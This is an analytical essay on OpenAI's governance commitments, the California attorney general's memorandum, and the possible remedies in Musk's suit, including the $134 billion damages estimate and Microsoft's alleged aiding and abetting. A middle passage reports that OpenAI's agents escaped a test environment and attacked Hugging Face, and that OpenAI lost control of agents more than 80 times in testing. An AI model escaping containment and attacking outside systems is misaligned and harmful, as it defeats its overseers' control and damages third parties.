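| Commitment | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements such as the Charter | Nobody, unless a particular person has a claim based on them | Until OpenAI revises them |
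| The Foundation's certificate of incorporation | Mainly the attorneys general | Until the directors amend it, within the limits of charity law |
| The memorandum with California | California's attorney general | Until both sides agree in writing to end it |
| The company's certificate of incorporation | The Foundation, and some large shareholders | Until the company amends it, with the Foundation's approval for any change of mission |

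The memorandum also contains an explicit statement of reliance. In its final clause, Attorney General Bonta says he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him, which OpenAI has asserted to be true in all material respects. His agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having omitted no material facts. Before agreeing to anything, Bonta had a written record of what OpenAI had assured him and of his reliance on it, two points that Musk spent years trying to prove in his own case from old emails.

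The protection the attorney general obtained still has gaps. The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board may decide to give that stock up. OpenAI must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. This gives him time to object, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum does not expressly give him a veto. It also sets no penalty for a breach, whereas billions of dollars depended on OpenAI's 2024 agreement with its investors. A future attorney general could also agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum without anyone else's consent.

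Donors and employees gain almost nothing directly from the memorandum. Its terms apply only to the two parties, and California courts rarely let outsiders enforce a company's agreement with a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had failed to provide jobs under contracts with the federal government. The California Supreme Court held that they could not sue, even though the jobs were meant for people like them. An early OpenAI donor would have a weaker case for enforcing the memorandum, because it offers her no benefit. But she did not sign it, so she gave up no claim of her own.

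Some employees could also gain a right to sue as shareholders. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation can sue on its behalf if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent is about $17 billion, which no ordinary employee owns. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, however, a stake of $2 million is enough. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. If the listing goes ahead, a researcher with $10 million in stock could bring such a case. Her right to sue would depend on the value of her shares, so a colleague who left in 2018 with no equity would not have it.

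People who join OpenAI now can rely on more than their predecessors could. A safety researcher who takes a job because the Foundation can halt a release is relying on a published commitment that she can check but cannot enforce herself. She also knows, or could find out, how the commitment might end.

The attorneys general's oversight faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking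 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees that OpenAI put growth first, it will be hard to maintain that the directors considered only the mission on safety matters, which was central to the 2025 deal. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

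The safety committee's best-known power, the right to halt a release, would not have stopped the attack, because the agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. The committee's wider authority over how OpenAI develops its models could have stopped it if the members had known what was happening. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

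Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also have used against a lab that had never been a charity for the same conduct. The memorandum had already entitled him to quarterly meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. He is suing both the company and the Foundation, whose control over the company was supposed to reassure the public.

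## What would be owed to those who relied, and by whom

If Musk had sued in time and proved that OpenAI broke its word, Gonzalez Rogers would still have had to decide what OpenAI owed him. The possible answers ranged from almost nothing to more than $100 billion. In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), the American legal scholars Lon Fuller and William Perdue described three ways to measure what someone owes for breaking a contract. The person who broke the promise can return what the other person gave, compensate them for what they lost by relying on the promise, or give them what was promised.

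Fuller and Perdue thought a refund had the strongest justification. If a lab wrongly keeps $100 of a donor's money, the donor is $100 poorer and the lab is $100 richer, a difference of $200. If the donor instead wastes $100 elsewhere because she trusted the lab, the difference is only $100. They found it harder to explain why she should get what the lab promised, since she never had it. They answered that people who rely on a promise often miss opportunities they cannot prove, and that the value of the promise is a practical substitute for those losses.

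In a case involving a charity, courts can also restore property to its charitable purpose and make a wrongdoer surrender its gains, even if these exceed anyone's loss.

| Remedy | What it would mean for Musk's $38 million |
|---|---|
| Return what he gave | $38 million, or about $60 million with interest at 5 percent a year until the trial |
| Make good what he lost | About $10 million if only the assurances of late 2017 misled him |
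| Give what OpenAI promised | A court order, because he never expected money back |
| Surrender the gains | As much as $134 billion, by his expert's calculation |
| Restore the purpose | Assets or control for the charity, and nothing for Musk |

Musk testified that he contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms," according to Bloomberg. A refund would be simple but not obviously fair. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced the donations and told the jury that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission, Local News Matters reported. Dudney was OpenAI's witness, but his conclusion is plausible for the gifts of 2016 and 2017, when OpenAI had no for-profit arm. In those years Musk largely got the research he was paying for. His stronger complaint is that OpenAI later moved the results into a company, which a refund would not undo.

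His loss from relying on OpenAI is hard to price. Once he had put money into a donor-advised fund, he could not take it back to buy Tesla shares. He could only have recommended that the fund give it to another charity, so the people who lost out are those that charity would have helped.

### How $38 million became $134 billion

In January 2026 Musk sought OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains, asking for $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The total was $78.8 billion to $134.5 billion.

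The figures came from Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan. According to OpenAI's description to the court, Wazzan multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. He put that part at 50 to 75 percent. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time. If the nonprofit's share was 26.2 percent, its stake was worth $131 billion, and half of that is $65.5 billion, Wazzan's low figure. Three quarters would be only about $98 billion, so his high figure implies a stake worth about $146 billion. For Microsoft, he attributed 26.2 percent of its share of the company to the nonprofit and applied Musk's percentage to that.

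Almost everything depends on the 50 to 75 percent. Wazzan based it on four things:

1. Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018.
2. The stake that a 2017 draft gave him in a for-profit company the founders were discussing.
3. His stake in his own AI company, xAI.
4. His contributions other than money.

Musk said he had provided roughly 60 percent of OpenAI's early funding, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI*. Musk also said in his complaint that he had lent the lab his name and recruited top scientists, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026).

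The other widely reported figure, $150 billion, has no published calculation behind it. TechCentral.ie's *Elon Musk demands Sam Altman's resignation in escalating legal battle with OpenAI* (2026) gave it on 9 April, two days after Musk filed an amended list of remedies that named no sum. Goldman repeated it after the verdict, but Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* still reported $134 billion at the closing arguments. OpenAI's rising value does not explain the difference. By the end of March the company said it was worth $852 billion, according to Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). At that value, Wazzan's method would have produced a top figure of about $230 billion if everyone's share had stayed the same. The $150 billion may be a loose rounding, and $134 billion is the safer number.

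### What was wrong with the calculation

OpenAI attacked the method at length in its *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026). Wazzan had said that Musk's contributions had to be compared with other people's, but under questioning he admitted that he had not worked out a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the staff. He said "the other guys" were in "the piece that's left over". He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but did not know who Kingma was. He also could not say how much of the 50 to 75 percent came from Musk's money and how much from his other help.

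The 2017 draft is an especially poor guide. It was based on Musk investing $100 million in the new company and becoming much more involved, and he did neither. His stake in xAI is no better a guide, because he set up that business for profit. Wazzan listed Musk's stakes in five companies and used only the largest. Both comparisons suggest what Musk might have owned as an investor in OpenAI, but he was a donor with no claim to its profits.

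Wazzan also treated all gains since the for-profit company's creation as wrongful, but the legal measure covers only the net profit attributable to the wrong. Some of OpenAI's value would presumably exist even if Altman and Brockman had been completely candid with Musk in 2017, because he might have objected and left anyway.

Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let Wazzan testify. She had sounded sceptical at the hearing, according to Drew in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*. But she wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the issue was not whether she agreed with him. She found that he had explained his factors, and noted that start-ups are hard to value and that a damages expert may assume liability and leave causation to other witnesses. Complaints that he had picked convenient factors affected the weight of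 his evidence, in her view. OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that the Microsoft part of his estimate counted the same gains twice. She deferred that question until after the trial but said Musk could not recover twice.

Her ruling set a low standard, and it seems unlikely that she would have awarded anything close to $134 billion. She was going to decide the remedies without the jury. Wazzan was the first witness she heard on the subject and had been testifying for an hour when the verdict ended the hearing, the Daily Journal reported.

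### Who would have received the money

Under the January claim, Musk would have kept the award and the OpenAI nonprofit would have paid most of it. At the top of Wazzan's range, the nonprofit would have owed him $109 billion, when its whole stake was worth about $130 billion. Taking most of the charity's remaining assets would have been a strange remedy for a complaint that insiders had looted it.

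In April Musk asked for the gains to go to the nonprofit instead. This fitted his complaint much better but left him without a usable calculation. Wazzan had testified that all of the gain he calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, so awarding that part, $109 billion of the $134 billion total, would in effect have meant the nonprofit paying itself. He had not analysed what Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI defendant had gained. The only gain he had attributed to anyone else was Microsoft's, at most $25 billion.

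Musk wanted Altman and Brockman to give the charity all the equity and other personal benefits they had obtained from the for-profit business. Piedmont Exedra put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at $30 billion and Sutskever's at $7 billion, although Sutskever was not a defendant. If Brockman did deceive Musk, it would be fairer to take his gains than the nonprofit's assets. But a court would still have had to separate what he gained by deceiving Musk from what he earned by helping to build the company, and nobody had done that.

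In his amended notice, on Law360, Musk also asked for three orders that did not involve money. One would have required the nonprofit and its companies to honour the founding commitments to safety and open research, and would have let the court review any future product release or fundraising that affected those commitments. Another would have removed Altman from the nonprofit's board and both men from their jobs at the company. The last, which Musk called the most fundamental, would have unwound the 2025 restructuring.

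OpenAI replied that the first order would make a federal judge supervise its business indefinitely and displace the attorneys general. This is a serious objection because judges are poorly placed to decide whether a new model is open or safe enough. On the removals, OpenAI cited section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, which lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. The attorney general brought both of the cases Musk cited to support removal.

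Musk asked to unwind the restructuring, but he had not tried to stop the final deal before it closed in October 2025, and his own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified to concerns about the earlier restructurings, not the final one. Unwinding only the final deal would have restored the capped-profit structure, which Musk also objected to. Unwinding the earlier restructurings too would have taken shares from thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

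### Seed money, staff work and later billions

Musk gave about 29 percent of what donors contributed between 2016 and 2020. That looks like a natural starting point for dividing OpenAI's gains, but other starting points are just as natural and give very different results. These use the values of October 2025:

| Way of measuring Musk's part | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| His gifts, returned without interest | None | $38 million |
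| His part of all donations plus Microsoft's $13 billion, applied to the whole company | 0.29 percent | About $1.4 billion |
| His part of donations from 2016 to 2020, applied to the Foundation's stake | 29 percent | About $37 billion |
| Wazzan's estimate | 50 to 75 percent | $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion |

Counting all dollars equally undervalues early money. A lab that cannot pay its first researchers may never attract investors, so $5 million in 2016 could have mattered more than $500 million in 2023. Wazzan made this reasonable point, but he could not say when OpenAI had become established enough for early money's advantage to fade.

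Asking what would have happened without each contributor does not settle how much each is owed either. Suppose Ellen gives a lab $100,000 for its first computers, Maya writes its software, and an investor pays $1 billion to turn the software into a product. If the business would have failed without any one of them, each can truthfully claim to have made all of its value possible, and the three claims add up to 300 percent of that value. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each person adds over every order in which they might have joined, and here it gives each of them a third. Dividing the value in proportion to the money each put in would give the investor 99.99 percent and Maya nothing.

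What they agreed to is a better guide to what they are owed. The investor bargained for a stake, and Maya may have too. Ellen gave her money away, so whatever it earned should go toward the purpose she gave it for. On this view, the charity need not divide its gains among its donors, and Musk's 29 percent would matter only if donors were entitled to be paid personally. The remaining question is whether the charity itself received enough for what it contributed.

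The experts disagreed about whether the nonprofit's deals with its own company and with Microsoft had treated it fairly. Schizer thought they had not. John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, called some of Schizer's opinions completely unsupported by quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. The Foundation's stake is worth far more than donors gave, but the donations are a poor measure of the value of the staff and technology the nonprofit handed over in 2019.

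The staff who left before OpenAI offered equity are the worst off. Wazzan accepted that employees had added to the nonprofit's value before 2019, but he never calculated how much. Most of these staff, unlike Ellen, did not mean to make a gift, and they received none of the equity that later recruits got. OpenAI could correct this cheaply. Giving them a thousandth of the company, worth about $850 million at its latest valuation, would cost every other owner only a thousandth of their holding. The law probably does not require this, but it would be fair to people who accepted low pay to work for a charity.

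### Whether Microsoft knowingly helped

Microsoft had promised Musk nothing, but he claimed it had aided and abetted OpenAI's breach of duty. Under the test in the January 2026 ruling published on FindLaw, he had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI's conduct was a breach and gave it substantial assistance or encouragement. Circumstantial evidence that Microsoft must have known would be enough, but a hunch that "something fishy was going on" would not. He also had to show that Microsoft meant to do the things that helped, though not that it wanted OpenAI to break a duty.

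Before the trial, Microsoft disputed only what it had known. The best-known evidence was a March 2018 email from its technology chief, Kevin Scott, who wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were aware of Altman's commercial plans. Gonzalez Rogers considered it together with executives' notes from October 2020, which included the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI. Microsoft also knew that Musk was a major donor, and in 2022 it saw OpenAI's plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control. She found that a jury could infer actual knowledge from this evidence and let the claim go to trial.

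Microsoft answered that nobody had told it about any conditions on Musk's gifts. OpenAI's application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and Microsoft could also point to the assurances in its contracts with OpenAI. At the trial, its lawyers said Microsoft had investigated thoroughly before investing and found no conditions, Litigation Daily reported. They presented Microsoft as a responsible partner that arrived after Musk had left OpenAI short of money and computing power.

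Scott's email proves less than it seems to. He was reacting to a plan to sell hardware for training AI, a year before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. He wrote that "ideologically" he couldn't imagine donors had paid for such a thing, which is a guess about their beliefs, not knowledge of a legal duty. He also wondered whether the donors knew, so he had not yet found out. The later evidence is stronger, but it applies only to the later investments, because Microsoft had already invested its first $1 billion when its executives discussed Musk's perspective in October 2020.

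Microsoft probably had a good legal defence, but its moral position is weaker. Scott had asked the right question, and Microsoft could easily have put it to the donors. Instead it relied on assurances from OpenAI, the one party with a reason to say that nobody would object.

If Musk had won, Microsoft might have had to give up a great deal. In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers cited *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), in which a California court held that investors who had helped a company's founders violate their duties could be required to surrender the profit on their shares. She planned to ask the jury which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused the harm. The jury never reached that question because the claim against Microsoft failed as too late, along with the trust claim it depended on.

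### What OpenAI could do without a court order

Musk's amended notice mentioned engineers who had "committed their careers" to OpenAI and a public that had given it tax benefits. But none of the orders he sought would have paid the engineers or given the public a say. Staff and the public therefore depend mostly on what OpenAI is willing to offer.

By apologizing, OpenAI would recognize that a broken promise wrongs people even if they later become rich. Lawyers usually advise against apologizing because a claimant can quote the apology in court. OpenAI therefore has good reason to be cautious towards Musk while he seeks an appeal, but little reason to be cautious towards the early staff, whose claims have almost certainly expired. The apology would have to be specific to be worth much. For example, OpenAI could admit that it recruited people with a policy of openness that Sutskever did not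 expect to last.

OpenAI could also release any former employee still bound by a non-disparagement agreement, and confirm in writing that former staff may describe what recruiters told them about the mission. This would help people whose complaints depend on private conversations and let the public judge how common such assurances were.

A say in governance would come closer to meeting the duty to consult. Former staff could elect one of the Foundation's directors, although Karnofsky's experience suggests that one vote would block few decisions. The Foundation could also give the public the advance notice it must give California's attorney general of a change of control or mission, so that people outside the United States could at least object before the change happened.

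OpenAI could also restore part of what it gave up. The Foundation could promise California that it will not surrender its controlling stock without the attorney general's consent, which would protect staff who joined because a nonprofit was in charge. OpenAI could also publish any of the nonprofit's work from before March 2019 that it has held back, for the sake of researchers who joined because the lab shared its science. That work is more than seven years old, so most of it probably has little commercial value, and any risks in releasing it should be easier to judge now.
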